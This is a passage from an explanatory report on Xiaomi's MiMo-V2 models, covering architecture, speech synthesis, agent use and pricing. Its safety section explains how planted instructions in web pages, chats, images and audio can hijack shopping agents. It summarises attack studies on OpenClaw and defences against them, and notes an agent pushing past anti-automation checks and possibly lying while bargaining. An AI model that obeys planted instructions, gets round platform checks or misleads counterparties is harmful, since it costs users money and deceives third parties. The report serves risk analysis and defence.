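| Context window | 1M tokens | 256K tokens | 8K tokens |
| Parameters | Over 1 trillion, 42 billion used per token | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Xiaomi designed MiMo-V2-Pro to be "the brain of agent systems". It was about three times as large as MiMo-V2-Flash and also combined sliding-window and global attention layers, but it had seven sliding-window layers for every global one instead of five. Global layers need more computing resources, so using a smaller share of them made a million-token window more practical. Like Flash, Pro used multi-token prediction to generate text faster. Xiaomi also trained it on tasks in many different agent frameworks, first with worked examples and then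 with reinforcement learning.

MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2-Omni both write text, and Pro did better on most of Xiaomi's agent tests. It scored 61.5 on Claw-Eval, 6.7 points more than Omni. The Decoder reports that it scored 78 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, which means it solved 16 more of the 500 problems than Omni. The two were level on the short everyday jobs in PinchBench. Pro was therefore most worth adding to a system for long or difficult work. Omni did the planning itself in the phone order and the TikTok upload.

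MiMo-V2-Pro could not take images, audio or video as input. Xiaomi's documentation limits these to MiMo-V2-Omni and its successor, and lists an error for requests that send an image to a model that doesn't accept them. In a combined system, MiMo-V2-Omni therefore had to describe what it saw and heard in text. This description could be much shorter than the original input. The dashcam film came to an estimated 114,000 tokens, and MiMo-V2-Omni's answer about it to fewer than 1,000 words. But MiMo-V2-Pro could plan only from the description, so if a cyclist was left out, nothing in its input would have indicated the omission.

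MiMo-V2-TTS was needed to produce speech because MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-Pro could answer only in text. Xiaomi's text-to-speech models were the only ones in its service that returned audio, but they could not call tools or reason before answering.

### One spoken request

Suppose a woman films her washing machine, which is making a grinding noise and showing the code E18. She says, "It's doing it again. Book someone to fix it, but not on Tuesday." An assistant built from the three models could handle this in four stages:

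| Stage | What it does | Where time goes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone app | Records her and decides when she has finished | Waiting through a pause to be sure | It stops recording before "but not on Tuesday" |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | Writes down the request, the code and the noise | Uploading and reasoning | It reads E18 as E10 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Looks up the code and books a repair | Reasoning and every step on a website | It plans well for the wrong fault |
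| MiMo-V2-TTS | Reads out the confirmation | Producing the first sound | It mispronounces the code or sounds too cheerful |

An early mistake is hard to catch later, because MiMo-V2-Pro receives E10 as text and never sees the display. It might detect that E10 is unrelated to grinding noises and have MiMo-V2-Omni process the clip again. Otherwise, the woman hears the wrong repair confirmed in a clear, pleasant voice.

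The delays add up too. MiMo-V2-Omni did not work on live streams, so it could not start until the recording was complete. It and MiMo-V2-Pro both reasoned before answering unless the developer turned reasoning off. If each wrote 300 tokens at an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the woman would wait 12 seconds, plus the time taken by the upload and the repair company's website. But MiMo-V2-TTS could send its audio in pieces, so playback could begin before it had finished the sentence. On its product page for the speech model, Xiaomi promises "real-time, seamless interaction" but gives no response time.

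*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of this kind. It describes the same two drawbacks and a third, the loss of tone and rhythm when a system reduces speech to text. But the text between stages also makes errors easier to locate, because a developer who finds "E10" in MiMo-V2-Omni's output knows which model made the error.

The survey also discusses when a system acts on a provisional interpretation of someone's words. A system that interprets speech as it arrives might start booking Tuesday before the woman says "not". Waiting for the whole recording is slower but avoids that mistake, provided the app has not cut her off.

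### Models that speak directly

Other developers have put listening and speaking into one model. Moshi processes the user's speech and its own as parallel streams, so it can listen while it talks. Xu and colleagues give its theoretical latency as about 160 milliseconds. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni combines understanding of video and sound, spoken output and tool calls. Such models can respond to a sigh or an interruption that a transcript would omit. When booking the washing machine repair, they would still have to wait for the website, but they could say something useful in the meantime.

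However, developers can see less of how the model reached a decision. Models can also give worse answers in speech than in text. On Big Bench Audio, a set of reasoning questions asked aloud, Xiaomi's own MiMo-Audio scored 72.9 when it answered in text and 60.2 when it answered in speech. Part of that gap may come from the test, because a second model transcribed the spoken answers before a third marked them. A gap that large isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model lost only three points, from 70.2 to 67.2.

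These results, reported in *MiMo-Audio*, may have encouraged Xiaomi to separate reasoning from speech in the V2 series, though its product pages don't give a reason. The separation also lets the speech model read out the answers of any text model, including MiMo-V2-Pro.

### How MiMo-V2-TTS made speech

Xiaomi says that MiMo-V2-TTS uses the "multi-layer codebook architecture" of MiMo-Audio. It did not publish the dimensions of MiMo-V2-TTS, so the figures here are MiMo-Audio's and may differ.

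The system starts with an audio tokenizer, a network that turns a recording into a series of numbers and can rebuild the sound from them. MiMo-Audio's tokenizer has 1.2 billion parameters. It divides each second of sound into 25 slices and describes each slice with entries from several codebooks, which are learned, numbered lists of patterns. Each codebook after the first corrects some of the error left by the previous ones. For example, if the first codebook contained the numbers 0, 10, 20 and 30, it would represent 27 as 30, and the second would supply the correction of −3.

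The language model uses eight of these codebooks, two with 1,024 entries and six with 128. Picking an entry takes 10 bits from a codebook of 1,024 and 7 bits from one of 128, so a slice takes 62 bits and a second of speech takes 1,550. A second of ordinary 16-bit audio at 24,000 samples a second takes 384,000 bits, about 250 times as many.

Despite this compression, the rebuilt speech still sounds like the same person. On Chinese test recordings, it scored 0.89 for similarity to the original speaker, where 1 is a perfect match. The tokenizer of GLM-4-Voice, another speech model, scored 0.33, but it uses only about a ninth as many bits and is of a type that mainly preserves the words.

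The codes also have to be useful to a language model, so the team trained the tokenizer to rebuild the recording and, at the same time, to give the model enough information to write the matching text. The team then kept the codes fixed and improved the part that rebuilds the sound by training it against networks that learned to distinguish real recordings from rebuilt ones.

Xiaomi's phrase "joint speech-text modeling" means that text and sound share one sequence. In MiMo-Audio, the language model treats four slices of sound (0.16 seconds) as one unit and predicts the next unit much as it would the next word. A smaller network then generates the unit's 32 codes, eight for each slice.

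If it chose all eight codes for a slice at once, the later corrections could not take the earlier choices into account, and the sound would be worse. Writing the codes one at a time would solve this but take 32 steps for the four slices. The team instead staggers them, so that each codebook runs one step behind the previous one. This takes 11 steps: four for the first codebook and seven more for the eighth to finish.

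MiMo-Audio generates speech by alternating between five text tokens and five units of sound, which together last 0.8 seconds. Five text tokens usually take longer than that to say, so the text runs ahead of the voice, and the model has already generated some of the coming words when it pronounces the current one.

### Training the voice

Xiaomi's release note says MiMo-V2-TTS was trained on "hundreds of millions of hours" of speech, while its product page says "over 100 million hours", or more than 11,000 years of continuous sound. Xiaomi also gives the lower figure for MiMo-Audio, so the two models may have used much of the same data. MiMo-Audio's recordings included podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts, interviews and conferences.

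Xiaomi then trained the speech model on a small set of high-quality examples that taught it to follow descriptions of a speaking style. The last stage was reinforcement learning, for which Xiaomi lists five goals: natural rhythm, stable sound quality, clear words, faithful copying of a given voice, and a tone that suits the situation.

The goals of stable and expressive speech can conflict. A model rewarded only for clear words might learn to read everything in the same careful voice. Xiaomi says it balanced the two goals, but doesn't say how it scored the speech or how much weight it gave each one.

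The list reads like a response to MiMo-Audio's known faults. In conversation, that model's voice could change partway through, its sound quality varied, it followed style instructions unreliably, and it often mispronounced symbols and formulas. Its team had said they would try reinforcement learning to make the model more stable. Xiaomi gives no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how many of these faults remained in MiMo-V2-TTS. These faults matter for an agent, whose answers often include prices, dates and codes like E18.

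### Directing a performance

With MiMo-V2-TTS, developers could describe the delivery they wanted in their own words, such as "sleepy, just woke up, slightly hoarse", whereas many text-to-speech systems offer a menu of emotions. They put the description in a style tag before the text. They could also add bracketed notes within a sentence to ask for a cough, a sigh, heavy breathing or a sudden laugh. The model generated these sounds as part of the speech, without inserting recorded clips.

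MiMo-V2-TTS also adjusted its delivery to the text. It put more stress on words in capitals, changed the rhythm for repeated letters, and made an angry sentence sound sharper even without an instruction. Developers could send the user's question along with the answer, which in some cases helped the model adjust its tone.

This lets the chain of models preserve some of the tone that text leaves out. MiMo-V2-Omni could note that the woman with the washing machine sounded annoyed, and MiMo-V2-Pro could pass "calm and brief" to the speech model along with the confirmation. The result would depend on how well a few words described her mood.

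The dialects included Cantonese and those of Sichuan, Henan and north-eastern China. The model could also imitate characters such as Sun Wukong, the Monkey King. But according to Xiaomi's guide to the service, *Speech Synthesis (MiMo-V2-TTS)*, developers could use only three voices: a default, a Chinese female and an English female. They could not clone a voice, although voice cloning was one of the goals of the reinforcement learning. The model may have been able to do it, and Xiaomi may have held the feature back for a later release.

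The same model could sing. Xiaomi said that, to its knowledge, no other commercial text-to-speech service handled both speech and singing in one model, with "no mode switching". But developers had to begin the text with a singing tag to get the best results. The documented format lets developers supply lyrics but not a melody, so the model presumably supplied the tune itself. Xiaomi's claim that it "accurately captures pitch and rhythm" is therefore hard to check, because listeners have no score to compare the singing with.

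### No published listening test

Xiaomi's launch pages for MiMo-V2-TTS include sample recordings, but no listening test, error rate or comparison with a named competitor. In a listening test, people usually hear unlabelled clips from several systems and rate how natural each one sounds. Xiaomi writes that "angry but trying to stay calm" produces "measurably different" speech from "angry" or "calm" alone, but doesn't publish the measurement.

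The nearest available figures are again for MiMo-Audio. On the Chinese part of InstructTTSEval, which tests how well speech follows a described style, it scored 70.5, against 51.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts. The scores came from Google's Gemini model rather than human listeners. In a separate test of plain reading, a speech recogniser got 2.0 per cent of the words wrong in MiMo-Audio's Chinese and 5.4 per cent in its English, compared with 2.1 and 3.2 per cent for a competing model, Step-Audio2-mini. MiMo-Audio therefore followed style descriptions well but was somewhat weak in English. MiMo-V2-TTS had extra training for clear speech and may have improved on this.

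### What Xiaomi actually connected

Xiaomi's announcements and the press coverage name these uses of the V2 models:

| Framework or product | V2 models named |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, OpenCode, Kilo Code | Pro and Omni |
| Cline | Pro |
| Hermes Agent | Pro, Omni and Flash |
| MiMo Claw, miclaw, Xiaomi Browser, WPS Lingxi | Pro |

The first four are agent frameworks from the launch offer. A fifth partner, Blackbox, was still testing its connection. Hermes Agent followed on 8 April. It is an open-source framework that keeps memories between sessions and builds skills from past tasks. None of the announcements included MiMo-V2-TTS in a framework, so developers had to call it through Xiaomi's own platform.

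Xiaomi's instructions for OpenClaw told users to set either MiMo-V2-Pro or MiMo-V2-Omni as the main model, so the two did not run together by default. A user who chose Pro got better planning but couldn't process visual or audio input without setting up a second model.

There is less evidence for the consumer products. 每日新闻摘录 (2026), a news digest on the Chinese portal Sina, reposted the March announcement in July. The repost lists MiMo-V2-Pro as available in MiMo Claw, the phone agent miclaw, Xiaomi Browser and WPS Lingxi, an assistant connected to Kingsoft's office software. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, also reported the connection to WPS Lingxi and said the model could work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Xiaomi, MiMo Claw, which runs OpenClaw on the company's servers so users don't have to install it, had moved to MiMo-V2.5-Pro by the time MiMo Claw was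 officially released in June.

None of these sources names a product that ran all three V2 models together. Some of the products they describe may have used MiMo-V2-Omni or MiMo-V2-TTS without the sources mentioning it. A phone agent, for example, could clearly use a model that can read the screen. But Xiaomi treated the combination as unfinished, listing "tighter integration" with MiMo-V2-Omni as a future plan on the speech model's page.

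### Listening back

Xiaomi described a full loop only in April 2026, when it introduced the V2.5 series. Its example starts with a request for a two-minute audio scene in which a grandfather in his seventies, with a hoarse voice and an old Beijing accent, plays chess under a tree while his five-year-old grandson watches ants and interrupts him with questions.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro writes the script and plans the timing and editing. One speech model, V2.5-TTS-VoiceDesign, creates each character's voice from a written description, and another, V2.5-TTS-VoiceClone, speaks the lines in those voices. Creating the voice and then copying it should help the grandfather sound like the same man throughout. Finally, MiMo-V2.5 listens to the recording and checks whether the characters are consistent, the rhythm is right and the scene matches the request.

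That last step was missing from Xiaomi's account of the TikTok video, in which MiMo-V2-Omni made a soundtrack but apparently never listened to it. In the washing machine example, the step would let MiMo-V2-Omni catch a mispronounced E18 before the woman heard it, but it would add another delay. Such a delay matters much less when producing an audio drama than in a conversation.

A developer could have built a simpler version of the loop in March, since MiMo-V2-Omni could listen to MiMo-V2-TTS's output. The main obstacle would have been having only three built-in voices, so the developer would have had to use style instructions to create both the grandfather and the boy.

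Xiaomi does not report how many attempts the scene took, which faults MiMo-V2.5 found, or whether the next version was better. MiMo-V2.5 may also share weaknesses with the speech model whose output it checks. Its audio encoder started from MiMo-Audio's weights, and the V2 speech model used MiMo-Audio's architecture. If the V2.5 voices did too, both models could miss flaws that this way of encoding sound tends to lose, even though a human listener would hear them.

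## What can go wrong when such a model buys and posts unattended?

MiMo-V2-Omni ordered a phone, bargained with a shop and posted a video using accounts for which a person or company was responsible. A mistake in such tasks is more serious than a wrong answer in a chat, because money may leave an account or strangers may see the result. The model could also follow instructions hidden on a web page or break a site's rules. Xiaomi does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of the model, so most evidence on these risks comes from tests of other models.

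### What a mistake costs

| What the model did | What a mistake could cost | A safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a phone | The price of the wrong phone, or of two | A card with a low limit, and the user's approval before payment |
| Bargained in a chat | A false claim or unwanted promise in the user's name | A maximum price and a list of what the model may offer |
| Published a video | An embarrassing or unlawful post that people have already seen | A separate account, and a draft for the user to approve |
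| Liked and commented on its own post | A warning or suspension for the account | Permission only for the actions the user asked for |

A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent the model from buying a phone with the wrong storage size. Requiring approval lets the user catch that mistake if the request shows the exact phone and storage size, seller, price and delivery address. The agent framework should copy those details from the checkout page, because the model may describe the right phone even after putting the wrong one in the basket.

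Xiaomi advertised that nobody intervened at any step. But asking a person to approve the purchase just before payment would hardly have slowed a task of perhaps 60 actions, and it would have been the last chance to catch a mistake before it cost money.

Letting the model decide when to ask for approval is risky. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight phone-operating agents on scenarios that included 216 labelled "Confirm", presumably ones in which the agent should check with the user first. The best agent, Seed 2.0 Pro, acted safely in 78.2 per cent of these 216, Claude Opus 4.6 in 61.6 per cent and Kimi 2.5 in 34.7 per cent. The model's judgement matters much less if the framework blocks payment until the user approves.

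Xu and colleagues point out that an agent can carry out an action without achieving the intended effect, so it should compare the result with the request, fix any mismatch and tell the user. MiMo-V2-Omni checked that its TikTok video was public, but Xiaomi doesn't mention a similar check in its account of the phone order.

### How planted instructions reach the model

With prompt injection, someone other than the user, such as the dishonest kettle seller described earlier, chooses what goes wrong. It works because the user's request, the framework's rules and the contents of web pages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers label where each part came from, and developers train models to put the user's request above anything on a web page. But the model follows this priority only because of its training, which a cleverly worded page can sometimes overcome.

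Strangers had many chances to manipulate the phone order, because anyone who wrote one of the Xiaohongshu posts, a seller's page or a chat message could have included instructions for shopping agents.

Pictures and sound add more risks. An image can contain writing too faint for a person to notice, or pixel changes too small to see that alter the model's output. A recording can contain a voice in the background. Xu and colleagues treat detecting whether speech is addressed to the assistant as a separate problem. This problem can arise without an attacker. For example, a woman who says "order two" in a video may be talking to her husband.

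Images and sound are also harder to screen than text. A filter can search a web page for suspicious phrases, but MiMo-V2-Omni's encoders probably turned images and sound into vectors, as in Xiaomi's later models, without producing a transcript to search. A developer would have needed separate software to extract the words, and that software would still miss an attack that used no words.

### 169 attacks on a working OpenClaw agent

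In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a rented server with a live browser, test accounts for email and chat, and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tested it with five models, attacking each 169 times. The attacks had five aims, including sending out private information, switching off the firewall and transferring money. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and the attacker's aim was achieved.

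This table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with a column for each place the researchers put the instruction. The number of attacks on each model is in brackets.

| Model | All (169) | Group chat (15) | Shared code (4) | Email (50) | File on the computer (50) | Public web page (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 100% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% |
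| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% |

The choice of model matters. Outside group chat, three of 154 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and 35 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But even with a low success rate, the risk accumulates when an agent runs for months. If each attack email had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an agent that received 35 of them would be more likely than not to obey at least one.

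The results for web pages are fairly reassuring for a shopping agent, but those for group chat are not, and OpenClaw seems to be part of the cause. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed group messages to the model under the "user" label, which it also used for the owner's requests, while tool results had a separate label. The model could therefore mistake a stranger in the group for its owner.

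This may have mattered for MiMo-V2-Omni. The seller's chat messages on JD.com came through the browser, so OpenClaw could return their text as a tool result. But frameworks had to send screenshots to Xiaomi's service in a user message, so any text in a screenshot, including a seller's advertisement, would have reached the model labelled as the user's. None of the five models in the study was Xiaomi's, and nobody seems to have measured whether this labelling made MiMo-V2-Omni easier to mislead.

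Images can also get past defences that stop text. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated agent that was given OpenClaw's own instructions and warnings and connected to the chat service Discord. Text alone failed. With an added image, adjusted step by step according to the model's responses, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the images, sent with a single text message, then made a real OpenClaw agent download and run a harmful program. Each image takes effort to make, so a casual shopper is less likely to encounter one than a crude instruction in a review. But even GPT-5.5, which is newer than MiMo-V2-Omni, was vulnerable.

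### What a defence can do

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence with two layers. The first searches incoming text for known attack patterns. The second examines every tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way, the attack success rate fell from 27.2 per cent to zero. On ordinary PinchBench tasks, the defence sent only eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

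The researchers wrote seven of the rules for the same kinds of attack they then tested, so zero is a best case, and they don't present it as general protection. Attackers who adapt do much better. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke most of 12 recently proposed defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

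The second layer is still more useful for a model that sees and hears, because it checks the action regardless of where the instruction came from. Shopping is a hard case because a click on "Buy now" looks the same whether the user or a dishonest seller prompted it, so a rule has to refer every purchase to the user.

Shops can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions, for example by pre-ticking the box for extra insurance. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) describes a test of this that combines 45 shopping tasks, seven kinds of deception and two versions of the safety instructions, making 630 cases for each agent. One version only warns that pages may be deceptive, while the other lists the tricks and how to respond to each. Comparing the two would help anyone writing instructions for an agent. However, the test stops after 15 steps,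 and the phone order probably took several times as many.

### The person at the other end

Xiaomi praised the model for working "like a real user in a real environment". But the customer service representative it bargained with on JD.com was human, and Xiaomi doesn't say whether anyone told them they were bargaining with software.

Disclosure matters here partly because the model might lie. The user had said he was a student, so the model could truthfully repeat that. But a model trying hard to get a discount might also invent a lower offer from another shop, and the seller would hold the customer responsible for the lie. Disclosure also matters because haggling takes up sellers' time. People limit how often they haggle because it takes effort, but an agent could haggle with 50 sellers at once at little cost, while each seller paid an employee to answer.

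One sentence at the start of the chat would be enough to tell the representative. The shop might then refuse to bargain and the user would lose a discount, but the shop would at least have made that choice knowingly.

Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's data. Anyone who posts such content must also declare it. These rules apply to services in China, such as TikTok's sister app Douyin, so an agent posting there would have to declare the content or leave that to its user. TikTok itself asks for labels on realistic AI-made scenes, which may not cover an animation of particles and cards. Viewers of Xiaomi's video could also tell from the model's comment what had made it, but nothing about the like showed that it came from a model.

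### May a user send a machine?

Xiaomi presented the model's recovery from "anti-automation interruptions" as a strength, but for the platforms it means that software continued after a check designed to stop it. TikTok's terms have long forbidden automated scripts that interact with the service, and Xiaomi doesn't say that TikTok, JD.com or Xiaohongshu had agreed to the demonstrations. If a platform objects, the user could lose their account.

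Companies that run Chinese apps had already resisted such an agent. In December 2025 ByteDance introduced a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping. Within days, some users had trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating that app. It then restricted the assistant in financial apps, some games, and apps that pay people for their activity.

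The fullest argument about these risks has taken place in an American court, where Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity had declined to make it do so.

Perplexity argues that because people may shop on Amazon, they may also have a tool do it for them. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) summarises the company's argument that an agent sent to shop acts no differently from a person using a browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also sees the assistant as the user's tool. It adds that large companies too often use the anti-hacking law to bully newcomers who make helpful tools.

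Amazon replies that the customer's permission is not enough, because Amazon owns the shop. In a statement quoted in Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the company compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complains that agents may store customers' passwords and that they ignore the recommendations it tailors to each customer. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also has to filter out the advertisements shown to agents before it charges advertisers. The last two complaints concern Amazon's income more than its customers' interests, but password storage is a real concern for users.

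In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban, holding that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. On 10 September it rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

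The ruling is narrow. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that it depended on how Comet worked. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant Muse for breaching those terms when it filed an amended complaint on 21 September.

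When OpenClaw with MiMo-V2-Omni ran on the user's own computer, it worked much like Comet. Xiaomi's servers received the state of the page and returned an action, and the user's browser contacted the shop. MiMo Claw, which runs OpenClaw on Xiaomi's servers, is closer to the arrangement the court didn't rule on. The ruling doesn't bind Chinese courts.

The delegation argument is strong for a single purchase, because the shop gets the same order and money, and the customer could have made every click in person. It is weaker for likes and comments, which other people value only because they suggest that a person cared enough to leave them. It is weaker still for the "e-commerce operations" and "data collection" that Xiaomi named as further uses, because an agent can repeat these tasks thousands of times, far more than any individual could by hand. Requiring agents to identify themselves would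 resolve the complaint about openness, but it would also let a dominant shop exclude every agent except its own.

It is also unclear who pays for an agent's mistakes. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes an industry association's warning that the August ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible. If the user is the one who accesses the site, they may also be the first to face a claim.

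### What Xiaomi published about safety

Of the twelve tests on Xiaomi's product page for MiMo-V2-Omni, only Claw-Eval is known to take account of forbidden actions. In the version published in April, 86 of its 300 tasks forbid certain actions, with 125 such rules in all. But Claw-Eval combines obedience to these rules with the rest of the task in one score, so we can't tell from Xiaomi's 54.8 how often the model broke a rule and how often it just failed to do the task. The evaluation section of Xiaomi's earlier *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming, search and tool use, but none of safety.

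Other developers do publish such results. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on an agent model that runs on the user's own device, includes 949 prompt injection attempts in banking, travel, office and shopping tasks. Another AI model writes each attack and may revise it up to six times. The report gives both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes. Both figures are necessary because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing every task.

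A similar document for MiMo-V2-Omni would have needed separate figures for instructions in text, images and sound. It would also have reported how often the model paid without asking, bought the wrong thing, or did something nobody had requested, such as the like on TikTok. Failures from inability would need to be counted separately. In one experiment in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted safely in 62.5 per cent of cases, unsafely in 7.5 per cent, and did neither in the other 30 per cent. A weak agent can look harmless because it never reaches the payment page, and become dangerous when an update makes it more capable.

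The figures would have to come from full records of the agent's actions. Claw-Eval reports that an ordinary AI judge missed 44 per cent of the safety violations found by the paper's own combination of logs, fixed rules and AI judgement.

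## How was it priced and used, and why was it withdrawn after three months?

Xiaomi charged little for MiMo-V2-Omni and at first let users of several agent frameworks use it for free. Usage on OpenRouter was heavy during the free period but very light a few weeks later. By then Xiaomi had released a successor, MiMo-V2.5, at the same price. It withdrew the older model, saying the new one was better.

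### What a task cost

Xiaomi listed MiMo-V2-Omni at $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. At the input rate, the dashcam film would have cost about 4.6 cents and the seven-hour podcast about 6.3 cents.

According to Dataconomy, a technology news site, two Chinese rivals of early 2026 both cost $0.30 for input, while output cost $1.10 for MiniMax M2.5 and $2.55 for Zhipu's GLM-5. MiMo-V2-Omni's input cost a third more, and its output price fell between the two. Both rivals specialise in programming and agent work, so the difference was roughly what a customer paid for visual and audio input. MiMo-V2-Pro cost $1 for input, two and a half times as much as MiMo-V2-Omni, and $3 for output.

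Input makes up most of an agent's bill, because the framework resends the task's history at every step. Xiaomi charged only $0.08 per million tokens for cached input. With caching, the provider keeps the results of processing a request, and if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model processes only what follows them.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, sends 60,000 tokens at each step and writes 500. If 90 per cent of the input is cached, the bill looks like this:

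| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2,700,000 | $0.08 | $0.216 |
| New input | 300,000 | $0.40 | $0.120 |
| Output | 25,000 | $2.00 | $0.050 |
| Total | 3,025,000 | | $0.386 |

Without caching, the same run would cost $1.25. A failed run costs as much as a successful one, so with caching, an agent that succeeded half the time would cost about 77 cents per completed task.

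In a real run, the request would start short and grow with each step. If the first step sends 10,000 tokens and each later step adds 2,000, about the size of a full screenshot, 50 steps send 2.95 million tokens in total, close to the total in the table. About 96 per cent of those tokens repeat earlier input. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the input by 3.7, because the later requests are the longest.

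A cached share of 90 per cent is realistic. *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), from the cloud-cost tracking company Vantage, estimates the share at 94.4 and 87.8 per cent for two later Xiaomi models. But a framework can easily lose the discount. If it deletes an old screenshot to save space, every later token shifts position, and the next request is charged at full price for those tokens.

### Free trials and a subscription

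At launch, Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-Pro free for a week through partner frameworks, including OpenClaw. Developers who called the models directly still had to pay. Xiaomi then extended the offer to noon on 2 April, Beijing time. OpenRouter, however, told OpenClaw users they had until 17:00 GMT, 13 hours later. A second free period ran from 8 to 22 April for users of Hermes Agent, who reached the models through a service called Nous Portal.

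For heavier users, Xiaomi introduced a monthly subscription called the Token Plan, which ranged from $6 for 60 million credits to $100 for 1.6 billion. MiMo-V2-Omni used one credit per token, while MiMo-V2-Pro used two credits per token, or four in very long requests.

Xiaomi estimated that the $6 plan covered about 120 "medium to complex tasks", which allows 500,000 tokens per task. The run in the table uses six times as many. If cached tokens used credits at the full rate, as the published terms suggest, the plan would have covered about 20 such runs at 30 cents each, slightly less than paying by use. On the $100 plan, the same run would have cost about 19 cents if the customer used all the credits.

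### What the usage figures show

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. These are its figures for MiMo-V2-Omni, from copies of its pages made at different times:

| Period | Tokens | What customers could get |
|---|---|---|
| A week ending around 2 April | 614 billion | Free use in the launch frameworks |
| A day in late April | 0.59 billion | Paid use, with MiMo-V2.5 at the same price |
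| A week in late May | 9.9 billion | Paid use, with MiMo-V2.5 at the same price or less |

OpenRouter did not say what period the first figure covers. It is probably a week, because the same page gives 4.79 trillion tokens for MiMo-V2-Pro, which is close to that model's weekly total in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* from about the same time.

Weekly use had therefore fallen by more than 98 per cent by late May. The end of free access must explain some of this, but many customers would also have switched to MiMo-V2.5, which had come out in the meantime. MiMo-V2-Pro gives a cleaner comparison. It led the weekly ranking with 4.39 trillion tokens around 1 April, while it was free, and fell to 1.76 trillion a week later. A free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus took first place with 6.27 trillion, so many of these users were evidently choosing whichever model was free.

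So the 614 billion tokens are evidence that people were willing to try MiMo-V2-Omni, but weak evidence of how many would have paid for it. Even with that usage, the model did not make the top ten.

Token counts also exaggerate the number of tasks. The run in the table counts as three million tokens, mostly the same history sent repeatedly. At that rate, the late-April figure represents about 200 runs a day. OpenRouter divides that day's use into 578 million tokens of input, 8.8 million of reasoning and 4 million of visible answers. At list prices, this would have cost customers about $257 with no caching, or about $90 if 90 per cent of the input was cached.

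Those are tiny sums for a company spending billions on AI, but they cover only use through OpenRouter. Xiaomi also sold access and subscriptions on its own platform, and it doesn't seem to have published usage figures for that platform. The OpenRouter (2026) figures exclude requests that users or apps keep private.

### The update of 27 March

After eight days, Xiaomi replaced the launch version with one that Artificial Analysis lists as MiMo-V2-Omni-0327. The new version followed instructions much better, and its combined programming score was 36.9, up from 35.5, according to the copies kept by Design for Online and LLMBase.

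Xiaomi does not appear to have explained what it changed, although it had published notes on the January and February updates of MiMo-V2-Flash. More training on agent tasks or on following instructions would fit the results. Xiaomi's documentation lists the model under a single undated name, so the update probably replaced the launch version for every customer at once. Developers whose agents behaved differently on 28 March may not have been able to find out why.

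### A successor after five weeks

MiMo-V2.5 entered public beta on 22 April. It cost the same as MiMo-V2-Omni for requests of up to 256K tokens. Its million-token context window also allowed longer requests, which cost twice as much. According to *MiMo V2.5*, a guide to running the model from the cloud company Vultr, Xiaomi released the weights on 28 April under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

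This table compares MiMo-V2.5 with the updated MiMo-V2-Omni, using Artificial Analysis's tests from that spring. The MiMo-V2.5 scores come from the copy kept by Design for Online.

| Test | MiMo-V2-Omni, 27 March | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20.4 | 25.2 |
| SciCode | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| τ²-Bench | 88.0 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.5 | 84.9 |
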